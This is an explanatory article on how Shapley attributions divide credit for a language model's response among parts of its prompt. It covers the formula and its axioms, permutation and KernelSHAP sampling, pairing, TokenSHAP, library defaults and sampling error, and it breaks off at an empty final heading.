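# How reliable are Shapley attributions of language model prompts when model calls are limited?

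## What does a Shapley attribution of a prompt measure?

A Shapley attribution divides credit for a language model's response among the pieces of the prompt, the text the model was given. Each piece gets a number for its part in the response, and the numbers add up to a fixed total. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in game theory in 1953 for dividing what a group of players earns together. Machine learning researchers later adopted it to explain predictions, usually under the name SHAP. They have used it with language models to decide how much a search engine owes the websites behind an answer, to find which words of a questionnaire influence a simulated customer's answers, and to check whether a model that answers questions about pictures uses the picture at all.

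### One prompt as a game

In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2024) asked language models to choose between two flights. Flight A is a five-hour trip for $200, while Flight B lasts only two hours but has a price of $350. The model must reply with a single letter. Meta's Muse Glimmer gave "A" a probability of 0.438. An attribution is meant to show how much of that probability comes from the prices and travel times, and how much from everything else in the prompt.

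A Shapley attribution starts with a choice of players, the pieces of the prompt that can receive credit. The number of players is n. Players can be tokens, words, sentences or whole documents. Tokens are the units in which models process text, and can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. A token of English is roughly three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Mohammadi divided the flight question into 49 players, mostly single words and line breaks, and kept each price or travel time together with its unit.

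A coalition is a subset of the players kept in the prompt while the others are absent. Mohammadi replaced each absent word with an underscore. Credit is always relative to a reference, the prompt with every player absent, which here is little more than rows of underscores. The payoff v(S) is a number computed from the model's response to coalition S. Mohammadi used the log-odds of answering "A", the natural logarithm of the probability of "A" divided by the probability of "B". It is zero when the two are equally likely, and about −0.25 when the probability of "A" is 0.438.

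The players, reference and payoff define the game. The total to divide among the players is the payoff of the complete prompt minus the payoff of the reference. The reference payoff is rarely zero, since even an empty string is a valid input to a language model, as Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) note in *llmSHAP*. The usual convention is to subtract the reference payoff from every payoff so that v(∅) = 0, which doesn't change any player's credit.

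### The formula and its axioms

The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is the change in payoff when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). It usually depends on which players are already in S. For example, "200 dollars" means little when surrounded only by underscores, but it can decide the answer when it appears with "costs" and a second price. A joint effect that differs from the sum of the players' separate effects is called an interaction. Without interactions, each player would add the same amount to every coalition, and no rule would be needed to divide the payoff.

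Shapley's rule averages a player's marginal contribution over all orders in which the players could arrive. With $\pi$ for an order and $P_i^{\pi}$ for the players that come before i in it:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Many orders put the same set of players ahead of i, so one can collect them and sum over subsets instead:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N,\;i\notin S}p(S)\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr),\qquad p(S)=\frac{|S|!\,(n-1-|S|)!}{n!}$$

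Here N is the set of all players and |S| is the number of players in S. Weisstein's *Shapley Value* explains that the weight p(S) is the probability that exactly the players in S precede i in a random order. The two forms are equivalent.

Player i is equally likely to arrive at any position in the order, so each coalition size gets the same total weight, 1/n. If the players are the 49 words of a prompt, the effect of removing one word from the complete prompt gets about 2% of the weight in that word's Shapley value. Roughly half the weight goes to prompts in which more than half of the words are absent.

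Why average in this way and no other? Shapley's argument was axiomatic. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, list four requirements:

- Efficiency: the players' credits add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them receive equal credit.
- Null player: a player that never changes the payoff receives zero.
- Linearity: if one payoff is the sum of two others, each player's credit is the sum of its credits in the two games, and multiplying a payoff by a constant multiplies the credits by it.

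Only the formula above satisfies all four axioms. (Shapley's own list had three. In the version Sobolev gives in *Shapley value*, efficiency already covers the null player.) Linearity is useful in practice because the log-probability of a ten-token answer is the sum of ten log-probabilities, so one can attribute each token of the answer separately and add up the results. Linearity does not let one convert credits from log-odds to probability in the same way, because probability is not a linear function of log-odds. The two scales generally give different credits for the same prompt.

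### Three players, six orders

A small game with invented payoffs shows the arithmetic. In it, a and b could be two prices, which mean little unless the prompt includes both, and c could be the word "costs".

v(a) = 1, v(b) = 0, v(c) = 0, v(ab) = 3, v(ac) = 1, v(bc) = 1, v(abc) = 4

Three players can arrive in six orders. Each row below gives what every player adds on arrival.

| Order of arrival | a adds | b adds | c adds |
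|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| a, c, b | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| b, a, c | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| b, c, a | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| c, a, b | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2** | **1.5** | **0.5** |

Every row adds up to 4, so the averages do too. The subset form also gives a value of 2 for a, which adds 1 to the empty coalition (weight 1/3), 3 to b (weight 1/6), 1 to c (weight 1/6) and 3 to b and c together (weight 1/3).

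A way to score the players with less computation is to remove each one in turn from the complete prompt and record the drop in payoff, called its leave-one-out effect. This takes only n + 1 payoffs. In the example, removing either a or b lowers the payoff by 4 − 1 = 3, and removing c lowers it by 4 − 3 = 1. The three effects add up to 7, although there are only 4 units to divide.

Player a is worth 1 by itself, a and b are worth 2 more together than apart, b and c are worth 1 more together than apart, and nothing else adds value. Removing a player also removes every interaction it takes part in, so the leave-one-out effects count the 2 and the 1 twice, which produces the excess. The Shapley values split each of them equally between the two partners, so a receives 1 + 1, b receives 1 + 0.5, and c receives 0.5.

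Leave-one-out undervalues redundant pieces. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) describes three documents, two with the same high-quality content and one that contributes nothing. If either duplicate is removed, the other still supplies the content, so both have a leave-one-out effect of about zero. Someone who discarded both for that reason would lose all of the content. Shapley values give each duplicate half of the credit.

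The leave-one-out effect still correctly measures something narrower, how much the prompt as written depends on one piece. On a real prompt, it can differ greatly from the Shapley value. When Mohammadi removed the 200-dollar price from the complete flight question, Muse Glimmer's log-odds for "A" fell by 1.88, but the estimated Shapley value of that price was 0.19. For the 350-dollar price of Flight B, the two measures had opposite signs. Including that price in the complete question raised the log-odds for "A" by 1.50, while its Shapley value was −0.03. Most of the prompts used to compute a Shapley value are missing many words, and in those prompts a price lacks much of the context it needs to affect the answer.

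### The cost of an exact value

An exact attribution needs the payoff of every coalition. Each of the n players is either present or absent, so there are 2^n coalitions. The same coalition appears in the sums of many players, so storing its payoff avoids recomputing it, but all 2^n payoffs must still be computed once.

An exact calculation with 10 players takes 1,024 model calls, which is feasible. With 50 players it takes about 1.1 × 10^15 calls, or roughly 36,000 years at a thousand calls a second. With 1,000 players, a prompt of perhaps 750 words cut into tokens, the number of coalitions has 302 digits, which is too many for faster hardware to help. Leaving coalitions out is not safe in general either, because each has a positive weight in the formula and a single missing payoff could change the result if it were unusual enough.

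Exact values are therefore available only for small games. Ye and Yoganarasimhan worked with eight product reviews per question, which takes 255 summaries, each evaluated separately. Mohammadi used 2,048 prompts to compute exact values for a game of eleven players (ten small changes of wording or layout and one change of price). The 49 pieces of the flight question would have needed 2^49 prompts, so Mohammadi estimated their values from 1,000 random orders, using up to 50,000 prompts for one question. Many users cannot run that many either. The number of model calls available for one attribution is the budget, m, and on a long prompt it covers only a tiny fraction of the coalitions.

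### Choosing a payoff and a way to remove words

Two parts of the game need more care with language models than with most other predictors. One is the value of a response, which is text and must be converted to a number before the Shapley formula can be applied. The other is the removal of a word, because there is no obvious way to represent its absence from a sentence.

Log-odds suit a reply that is one of two letters. Mohammadi preferred them to probabilities partly because the probability scale compresses differences near zero and one. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, never gave the cheaper flight a probability above one in a thousand, however many blank lines Mohammadi inserted after the question. It would have looked unaffected on the probability scale, but its log-odds moved across a range of 5.19.

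For longer responses, a common payoff is the log-probability of a fixed target text. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adds this payoff to Captum, an open-source library for explaining models. The user specifies a target or accepts the model's most likely response, and the software sums the log-probabilities of its tokens. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), a related attribution method that does not compute Shapley values, uses the log-odds of the whole original response, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the response's probability. Both payoffs require access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services withhold or return only in part. They also measure only how likely one particular text remains when the prompt changes, not what the model would write instead.

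When probabilities are unavailable, one can have the model answer each coalition and compare the texts. *TokenSHAP* (Goldshmidt and Horovicz, 2024) represents each response by its word counts, giving rare words more weight, and takes the cosine similarity to the response for the full prompt. Naudot and colleagues do the same with embeddings, vectors from a separate model that place texts of similar meaning close together. Similarity takes little computation and works with any model, but it can miss differences in meaning, because two responses that differ only by a "not" share nearly all their words. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) describes another payoff for search engines, in which a second language model grades the answer written from each subset of sources. The credits then divide up the grade of the answer written from all the sources, and a source that changes the wording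 without improving any grade gets no credit. Payoffs based on generated text also vary with any randomness in that text.

Some payoffs measure something other than the likelihood or quality of an answer. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that read an image and a question together. Its payoff is how far a coalition moves the model's answer toward the one it gives with no image. A high value for a word therefore means that the word moves the model toward that no-image answer, not that it supports the answer the model gives.

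The simplest way to make part of a prompt absent is to delete it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the tokens of the excluded passages, and Goldshmidt and Horovicz join the tokens that remain. The remaining text is usually readable when a whole passage is deleted, but deleting scattered words leaves fragments. Replacing the absent words with a placeholder keeps the gap visible and the other words in position. The placeholder can be an underscore, a special mask token or the padding token that models use to fill out short inputs. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues leave the text unchanged and block the model's attention to the absent tokens.

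The literature disagrees about how neutral the replacements for removed words are. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) defends a mask token, such as one replacing "green" in "He is a green hand", as a clean baseline that introduces no unnatural input. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) warns that models may behave erratically on fixed replacements such as padding tokens, and Mohammadi concedes that a model can respond strongly to a line of underscores. The warning seems better founded for Shapley values, because the formula gives so much weight to prompts that are mostly gaps, and masking forty words disturbs the input much more than masking one.

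Miglani and colleagues recommend natural substitutes instead. In a sentence about a lawyer named Dave who lives in Palm Coast, Florida, they replace the city with Seattle and the name with Sarah. Every coalition is then a fluent sentence, though it may be false, for example by placing Seattle in Florida. The substitution also changes the reference, so the city's credit now measures the effect of Palm Coast compared with Seattle, not the effect of naming a city at all.

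### Three questions to keep apart

Someone who reads that a word earned a credit of 0.19 can doubt the number on three separate grounds.

*Is the estimate close to the exact value?* Sampling error is the difference between an estimate and the exact Shapley value of the same game that arises from evaluating only some of the coalitions. It shrinks as the number of model calls grows. Mohammadi's estimate of 0.19 for the 200-dollar price has a standard error of 0.02, which reflects only the variation due to which orders were sampled.

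More model calls bring an estimate closer to the exact Shapley values of the chosen game, but they cannot settle whether that game is the right one. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) treats how to remove information and how to estimate the values as two independent sources of difficulty. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) adds the choice of which model behaviour to measure. Mohammadi tested the effect of changing the game for the model Qwen 3.8 27B on sixteen flight questions. With underscores as placeholders and log-odds as the scale, the prices and travel times received a median of 19.1% of all credit in absolute value. Under eight other combinations of placeholder and scale, the median stayed between 16.4% and 24.6%. The overall share was therefore fairly stable for this one model, but the medians don't show how far the credit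 of any single word moved. Changing how the prompt was divided into players had a much larger effect.

An exact Shapley value from a sensible game can still fail to support the conclusion someone draws from it. Mohammadi applied ten small edits to the flight question in all 1,024 combinations, so these values contain no sampling error. One edit put the two flights on a single line instead of two. Its Shapley value for Muse Glimmer was −0.08, close to zero. Yet the edit raised the log-odds of "A" by 0.38 when it was the only change and lowered them by 0.38 when it was added to the other nine. The Shapley value averages such effects, so a value near zero doesn't mean that the layout had no influence on the answer.

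## How do sampling methods estimate Shapley values, and what happens when calls run short?

Most estimates come from one of two sampling methods. Permutation sampling draws random orders of the players, and KernelSHAP draws random coalitions and fits a regression to their payoffs. Given enough calls, the estimates from both methods approach the game's exact Shapley values.

### Permutation sampling

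Instead of averaging over all n! orders of arrival, permutation sampling averages over a few random ones:

1. Shuffle the players into a random order.
2. Start from the reference and record its payoff.
3. Restore the players one at a time in that order, and record the payoff after each arrival.
4. Credit each player with the change in payoff at its arrival.
5. Repeat with new orders and average each player's credits.

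Evaluating one order of n players requires n + 1 payoffs. Every order begins with the empty prompt and ends with the complete one, so a program that stores those two payoffs needs only n − 1 new calls for each further order. With 1,000 calls, it can evaluate 20 orders of 50 players or five orders of 200 players. It can't complete even one order of 1,000 players, which requires 1,001 calls.

The estimate is unbiased because the expected credit from one random order is the exact Shapley value. The credits add up to the right total after any number of complete orders because the intermediate payoffs cancel, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual credits are accurate.

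In the three-player game, an estimate from two orders can rank the players wrongly. The exact values are 2 for a, 1.5 for b and 0.5 for c. Suppose the sampler draws the orders a, b, c and a, c, b. The credits for a, b and c are (1, 2, 1) in the first order and (1, 3, 0) in the second, which average to 1, 2.5 and 0.5. These estimates correctly sum to 4, but they rank b first. Player a arrived first both times, so neither order includes the 3 units a adds when b is already there. Of the fifteen possible pairs of different orders, three rank b first and two leave a and b tied.

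### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, treats the credits as the coefficients of a linear model. The model predicts the payoff of a coalition by adding up its members' credits. With v(∅) = 0, the credits minimise

$$\sum_{\emptyset\neq S\subsetneq N} w(S)\left(v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\right)^2,\qquad w(S)=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

under the constraint that they sum to v(N). The weights w(S), called the Shapley kernel, are largest for coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly complete. If one draws coalitions of 50 words in proportion to these weights, about 23% contain either a single word or all but one, and fewer than 1% contain exactly 25. For the empty and complete prompts the formula would divide by zero. Those two payoffs enter as exact conditions instead.

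A linear model has no interactions, so it usually fits the payoffs of a prompt badly. Its coefficients are nevertheless the exact Shapley values if the regression includes every coalition, as Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988. The reason becomes visible once one solves the constrained problem:

$$\phi_i=\frac{v(N)}{n}+\sum_{S\ni i,\;S\neq N}(n-|S|)\,w(S)\,v(S)-\sum_{S\not\ni i,\;S\neq\emptyset}|S|\,w(S)\,v(S)$$

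Inserting the kernel gives

$$(n-|S|)\,w(S)=\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!},\qquad |S|\,w(S)=\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}$$

These are the weights in Shapley's formula. The left weight applies to a payoff just after player i arrives, and the right weight to a payoff just before. Other weights would still give a best linear fit, but generally not the Shapley values.

With three players, all six weights are equal and the regression is simple enough to do by hand. Coalition a has a payoff of 1, which implies φ_a = 1. Coalition bc also has a payoff of 1, which implies φ_a = 3 because the credits must sum to 4. Least squares gives the midpoint, 2. Similarly, φ_b is the midpoint of 0 and 3, and φ_c is the midpoint of 0 and 1. The resulting values of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 match the exact Shapley values.

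On a long prompt, the full regression requires as many model calls as Shapley's formula, so KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to w(S) and fits the regression to those. Each payoff then helps determine every player's credit, whereas in permutation sampling a payoff enters the marginal contributions of only two players, the one that has just arrived and the one that comes next.

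The sampled version is not strictly unbiased. Mayer and Wüthrich point out that there is always a chance that a random draw contains too few different coalitions to determine the credits. Such a draw gives no unique estimate, so the average over all possible draws is undefined. They show, however, that the estimates converge to the exact values as the sample grows.

### Why pairing helps

Paired sampling improves both methods. In permutation sampling, it means running each sampled order a second time in reverse. In KernelSHAP, it means evaluating each sampled coalition together with its complement, the players it leaves out.

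In the example, the reverse of a, b, c is c, b, a, which gives credits of (3, 1, 0). Averaging these with the credits from the original order, (1, 2, 1), gives the exact Shapley values of 2, 1.5 and 0.5. The same is true of any order of these three players and its reverse.

All interactions in this game involve two players. When two players have a joint effect, the one that arrives later is credited with all of it. Averaging an order with its reverse therefore gives each player half, which matches the Shapley value. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that one order and its reverse give exact Shapley values for any number of players, provided no interaction involves more than two. Paired KernelSHAP is also exact in that case, once the sampled coalitions determine a unique solution. Both methods then need as few as 2n payoffs for n players, including those of the empty and complete prompts, or 100 calls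 for a prompt of 50 words.

A more general explanation comes from Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. They split the payoff into two parts, using the complement S^c of each coalition:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(S^c)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(S^c)}{2}$$

The two parts add up to v(S), and the Shapley values depend only on the odd part. In the three-player game they look like this:

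| Coalition | Payoff | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| c | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| a, b | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| a, c | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b, c | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a, b, c | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The even part has the same value for a coalition and its complement. A player's contributions to it in an order and in the reverse order cancel, so the even part adds nothing to any Shapley value. Pairing each order with its reverse makes this cancellation exact in every pair, whereas unpaired orders cancel only approximately, after many draws. In paired KernelSHAP, the regression fits the odd and even parts separately, with the same benefit.

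The odd part of this game is −2 for the empty coalition, and a adds 2 to any coalition it joins, b adds 1.5 and c adds 0.5. There are no interactions, so the order in which a, b and c join doesn't change their contributions.

The mirror image in each pair uses calls that could have gone to a new random sample. If a payoff had no even part apart from a constant, one could calculate the complement's payoff from the coalition's own, and half of the calls would be wasted. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing never increases the asymptotic variance of KernelSHAP, but they compare equal numbers of pairs and single coalitions, which gives the paired version twice as many calls. The case for pairing at an equal budget is therefore mostly empirical. Fumagalli and colleagues cite several studies in which pairing greatly improved the estimates.

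### Interactions of three or more players

Suppose the three players together produce 3 extra units, raising the complete prompt's payoff from 4 to 7. By symmetry, each player's Shapley value rises by 1, to 3 for a, 2.5 for b and 1.5 for c.

The order a, b, c now gives credits of (1, 2, 4), because c arrives last and completes the set. The reverse order gives (6, 1, 0), with credits still listed for a, b and c. Their average is 3.5 for a, 1.5 for b and 2 for c, which ranks c above b. A three-way effect goes to whichever player arrives last, so b gets none of it because it is in the middle of both orders. Averaging over all three pairs of orders, each with a different player in the middle, gives the exact values.

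An interaction of three players generally affects both the even and odd parts of the payoff, so pairing removes only some of the error. Prompts probably contain many such interactions, like the one among the two prices and the word "costs" in the flight question.

Mayer and Wüthrich show that if the players in a group interact only in pairs, and only with each other, paired permutation sampling estimates their credits exactly, even if the rest of the prompt has interactions of any order. Paired KernelSHAP lacks this property because it fits all the credits jointly, so errors in one place can shift the others.

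Permutation sampling isn't necessarily better overall, though. In an example with ten players, Mayer and Wüthrich found that a pair of orders gave more precise estimates than a pair of coalitions. But a pair of orders takes about 2n calls, compared with two for a pair of coalitions, and after adjusting for this difference they found KernelSHAP more precise.

### Does TokenSHAP estimate Shapley values?

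*TokenSHAP* describes a third method, which runs the model on the prompt with each token removed in turn and on a random sample of other token subsets. The number of sampled subsets depends on a sampling ratio. The payoff of each shortened prompt is the similarity of its answer to the full prompt's answer. A token's raw score is the average payoff of the sampled prompts that include it, minus the average payoff of those that don't. The scores are then normalised.

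The procedure has no Shapley weights, so it is worth checking what it calculates. At a sampling ratio of zero it uses only the n single-token removals. If L_i is the leave-one-out effect of token i and $\bar L$ is the mean of these effects, the raw score works out as

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(L_i-\bar L\right)$$

This is the leave-one-out effect, scaled up slightly and shifted so that the scores sum to zero. These changes don't affect the ranking. In the original three-player game, a and b each get a raw score of 1 and c gets −2, although c's Shapley value is positive.

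Adding random subsets creates a different problem, because it can inflate the scores. Suppose a 50-token prompt is tested with 50 single removals and 50 random subsets that each keep about half of the tokens. Answers to the nearly complete prompts have an average similarity of 0.9, and answers to the half-length prompts average 0.3. A token that has no effect appears in 49 nearly complete prompts and about 25 half-length ones, which together average about 0.70. It is missing from one nearly complete prompt, whose similarity is 1 because removing the token changes nothing, and from about 25 half-length ones, which together average about 0.33. The token's score is the difference, 0.37, although its Shapley value is zero. Other tokens get a similar bonus, so the ranking may survive, but the sizes of the scores mean little.

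More calls don't fully fix this. Once the sample includes every subset, the difference between the plain averages equals the Banzhaf value, a game-theory index that weights every coalition equally. About 97% of the subsets of 50 tokens contain between 18 and 32 tokens, so nearly complete prompts barely affect the averages. The Banzhaf and Shapley values agree when no interaction involves more than two players, but can differ otherwise. In the game with the three-way effect, the Banzhaf values are 2.75, 2.25 and 1.25, which add up to 6.25 instead of 7.

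The experiments in *TokenSHAP* do not establish how well its scores approximate Shapley values for long prompts. They compare the scores with values from exhaustive computation and find that extra subsets begin to improve the match at a sampling ratio of about 0.4. For 50 tokens, that ratio would require about 450 trillion subsets. The printed pseudocode never adds random subsets, because it takes the smaller of two numbers where the larger seems intended. In another test, words inserted at random scored lower than the original words by 0.033 on average, compared with 0.017 for random scores, but a leave-one-out ranking could also pass this test. With few model calls, TokenSHAP is best read as a version of leave-one-out.

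### Fewer calls than players

A long prompt split into tokens can easily have more players than the budget allows calls, in which case permutation sampling cannot finish even one ordering. If it stops after 500 of 1,000 players, the other 500 have no estimate. Recording them as zero would be a mistake, since nobody has measured their effect.

KernelSHAP fails less visibly. It has n unknown credits and one constraint, so it needs at least n − 1 suitable coalitions for a unique answer. Suppose we know only the payoffs of the empty prompt, the complete prompt and a alone in the three-player game. Then φ_a = 1 and φ_b + φ_c = 3. Any split of those 3 units between b and c fits the data perfectly, so a perfect fit here is not evidence that the credits are accurate.

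Pairing each coalition with its complement makes the shortage of calls worse. The credits must sum to a known total, so the sum for a coalition determines the sum for its complement, and the complement adds no new equation. Paired KernelSHAP therefore needs about 2n calls before its answer is unique.

With fewer calls, many solutions fit the payoffs equally well, so a program needs an extra rule to choose one. A common rule is a sparsity penalty, which favours solutions where most players get exactly zero. This can work well if only a few words matter, but we can't check that assumption from the payoffs alone.

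### What the software does by default

Two widely used Python packages implement these methods, with very different defaults. KernelExplainer in the package SHAP uses 2n + 2,048 samples, always more than the number of players, n. But its default regularisation setting, "num_features(10)", selects ten players and sets the credit for the rest to zero. Version 0.47.0 introduced this default on 5 March 2025, according to SHAP's *Release notes*. The earlier default used a statistical criterion to choose how many players to keep when the sample covered less than 20% of the coalitions, so the same script can give different results under different versions.

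Dropping players also changes the credits of those that remain, because the total stays the same. If KernelSHAP may keep only a and b in the original three-player game, it splits c's credit of 0.5 between them and gives them 2.25 and 1.75, even when it has every payoff. On a prompt of 50 words where each word is worth 0.1, ten selected words would share the total of 5 and average 0.5 each, five times their Shapley value. More calls do not remove this error, so a user who wants credits for all 50 words has to change the setting.

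SHAP's PermutationExplainer runs each order forward and in reverse, and its older interface does this ten times by default. The explainer needs no penalty. According to SHAP's *Permutation explainer* notebook, the credits sum to the correct total however many evaluations one uses, but as the example with two orders showed, this doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

The ShapleyValueSampling class in Captum, the other package, draws 25 independent orders and does not reverse them. Captum's KernelShap class takes only 25 samples by default, according to both the source code and the signature in its *KernelShap* documentation. The explanatory text in the code gives the default as 50.

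| Explainer | Default evaluations | With 50 players | With 1,000 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP KernelExplainer | 2n + 2,048 | 2,148 | 4,048 |
| SHAP PermutationExplainer, older interface | 20(n + 1) | 1,020 | 20,020 |
| Captum ShapleyValueSampling | 25n + 1 | 1,251 | 25,001 |
| Captum KernelShap | 25 | 25 | 25 |

These figures assume a single reference prompt and no batching. With several reference prompts, each SHAP evaluation requires a model call for each one.

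Captum's KernelShap is the one most likely to run short of calls unnoticed. It uses two of its default 25 samples on the empty and complete prompts, which leaves 23 random coalitions. Together with the constraint on the total, these supply at most 24 independent equations, so the default cannot determine the credits of more than 24 players. The class doesn't compare the number of samples with the number of players, and it fits an ordinary regression without a penalty. When several solutions fit equally well, the scikit-learn fitting routine picks the one with the smallest sum of squared credits. In the example where only a's payoff was known, this rule would give b and c 1.5 each, because an even split has the smallest sum of squares.

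These defaults therefore return 50 definite-looking credits for a 50-word prompt. Two words that appear in the same random coalitions get identical credits, whatever their real effects, and a word with no effect can get a sizeable credit because it appeared alongside words that matter. SHAP's KernelExplainer, with its budget lowered to 25 calls, would instead return at most ten nonzero credits for the same prompt. The two results would differ largely because of the rules for choosing a solution, rather than the model's behavior.

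Some software stops with an error when the budget is too small. According to a copy of its source code, SHAP's Exact explainer, which evaluates every coalition, does this if the user sets a limit below 2^n evaluations. An error is less convenient than a list of credits, but it makes clear that the credits were not computed.

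## How large is the sampling error on a long prompt?

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the exact Shapley value across repeated samples. If the errors are normally distributed, about 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the exact value. Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP have standard error formulas that depend on prompt length in different ways.

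### Permutation sampling

A player adds different amounts in different orders. Let s be the standard deviation of these marginal contributions. In the three-player game, a adds 1 in half of the orders and 3 in the other half, so its s is 1. Averaging over T independent orders gives a standard error of s/√T. One order of n players takes about n calls, so m calls pay for about m/n orders:

$$\text{SE}\approx s\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}$$

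Halving the error takes four times as many calls. Doubling the number of players at a fixed budget raises the error by about 41%, if s stays the same.

The error differs between players because s differs. A word that never changes the payoff has an s of zero, and permutation sampling gives it a credit of exactly zero after a single order. The error is largest for words whose effect depends most on what else is in the prompt. One can estimate s from the spread of a player's credits across the sampled orders, but this needs more than a handful of orders, and 2,000 calls are enough for only two orders on a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

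There is also a guarantee that needs no estimate of s. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, rank the sentences of a retrieved text so that the least useful can be dropped before a language model reads it. They assume that every payoff lies between 0 and some maximum B. With probability 1 − δ, the sampling error of every player is then at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{T}}$$

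With the 50 orders used for about ten sentences, the formula guarantees at 95% confidence only that each estimate is within 0.49B of the exact value, or about half of the payoff range. Actual errors are usually much smaller, because the bound allows for marginal contributions that vary across the entire range. Going from ten players to 1,000 requires only 1.8 times as many orders for the same guarantee, but each order takes about 100 times as many model calls.

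### KernelSHAP

For KernelSHAP, Mayer and Wüthrich proved that the errors approach a normal distribution as the number of sampled coalitions grows:

$$\sqrt{m}\,(\hat\phi-\phi)\;\Rightarrow\;\mathcal N\left(0,\;J^{-1}\,I\,J^{-1}\right)$$

The credits have a known total, so the last player's credit follows from the others, and the theorem covers only the other n − 1. For each coalition, let x be the vector of zeros and ones that shows which of those n − 1 players are present, with 1 subtracted from every entry if the last player is present. The matrix J is the average of xxᵀ over the coalitions that KernelSHAP draws. The matrix I is the average of xxᵀ multiplied by the squared residual. A residual is the gap between a coalition's payoff and the sum of its members' exact credits.

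The residuals depend on the game, unlike J, which depends only on which coalitions the method draws. If the payoff has no interactions, there are no residuals, and KernelSHAP is exact once it has enough coalitions for a unique solution. Every interaction adds to the residuals and therefore to the error.

Mayer and Wüthrich tested the theorem on a four-player game, repeating the estimation 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes from 256 to 65,536. The spread of the estimates closely matched the formula even at 256. This was an easy test because a four-player game has only 14 coalitions to sample, so 256 draws include each one about 18 times on average. With a long prompt, hardly any medium-sized coalition is drawn more than once.

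The matrices hide how the error depends on n, but one further assumption makes this visible. Suppose the squared residual averages σ² whichever players are present. Then I equals σ²J, and the covariance of the estimates is σ²J⁻¹/m. What remains is to work out which coalitions KernelSHAP draws:

1. It draws a coalition of size k with probability n/(2H·k(n − k)), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1).
2. A random coalition of size k contains player i and lacks player j with probability k(n − k)/(n(n − 1)).
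3. Multiplying the two probabilities and adding over all sizes from 1 to n − 1 gives 1/(2H), the chance that a sampled coalition contains i but not j.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, derived the full regression matrix, whose entries are the probabilities that two players are both present. Each player is in half of the coalitions, so the diagonal entries are 1/2. By the third step, the other entries are 1/2 − 1/(2H). A matrix of this form multiplies any list of numbers that sum to zero by 1/(2H). The errors of the credits do sum to zero, because the total is fixed, and inverting the matrix on such lists gives

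$$\text{Var}(\hat\phi_i)\approx 2H\left(1-\frac1n\right)\frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

This approximation is calculated from the results of the two papers, but neither states it. H grows only logarithmically, from 4.5 at 50 players to 7.5 at 1,000, so prompt length has a mild direct effect on the error as long as m stays far above n.

In the three-player game, assuming a constant σ² gives the right average variance but the wrong variance for each player. The squared residuals of the game's six coalitions average 1.17, so the formula gives every player a variance of 2.33/m. The theorem's matrices give 2.17/m for a, 3.42/m for b and 1.42/m for c. The formula therefore understates the standard error of b by 17% and overstates that of c by 28%.

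The other condition, m well above n, matters more in practice. In *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found that the residuals of the linear fit determine the leading term of KernelSHAP's error. For a version with a small penalty on large coefficients, they proved that this term dominates once m is of the order of n(log n)⁴. They don't specify the constant, so a user can't work out from the theorem whether 2,000 or 20,000 calls are enough for 1,000 tokens.

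As m falls towards n, the fit has less spare data to average out the residuals. In an ordinary regression with normally distributed predictors, the variance grows by a factor of about m/(m − n). That factor is 1.1 at ten calls per player, 2 at two calls and 11 at 1.1 calls.

According to the formulas, permutation sampling has a smaller error than KernelSHAP for a token in a 1,000-token prompt only if the token's s is below about 12% of σ. For 50 players, the threshold is about 42%. Many tokens in a long prompt may well fall below the 12% threshold, since a comma or an article rarely changes the payoff much. KernelSHAP has the same error for these tokens as for important ones, because its error formula has no term that depends on the individual player.

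Paired sampling cancels the even part of the residuals but halves the effective sample size. At an equal budget well above 2n, pairing therefore reduces the variance if the even part accounts for more than half of σ². The even part apparently exceeded half in Covert and Lee's experiments on four tabular datasets, where KernelSHAP without pairing needed 2.5 to 14 times as many samples to reach the same error. The gain was smallest on the dataset with 100 genes as players.

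### A prompt of 1,000 tokens

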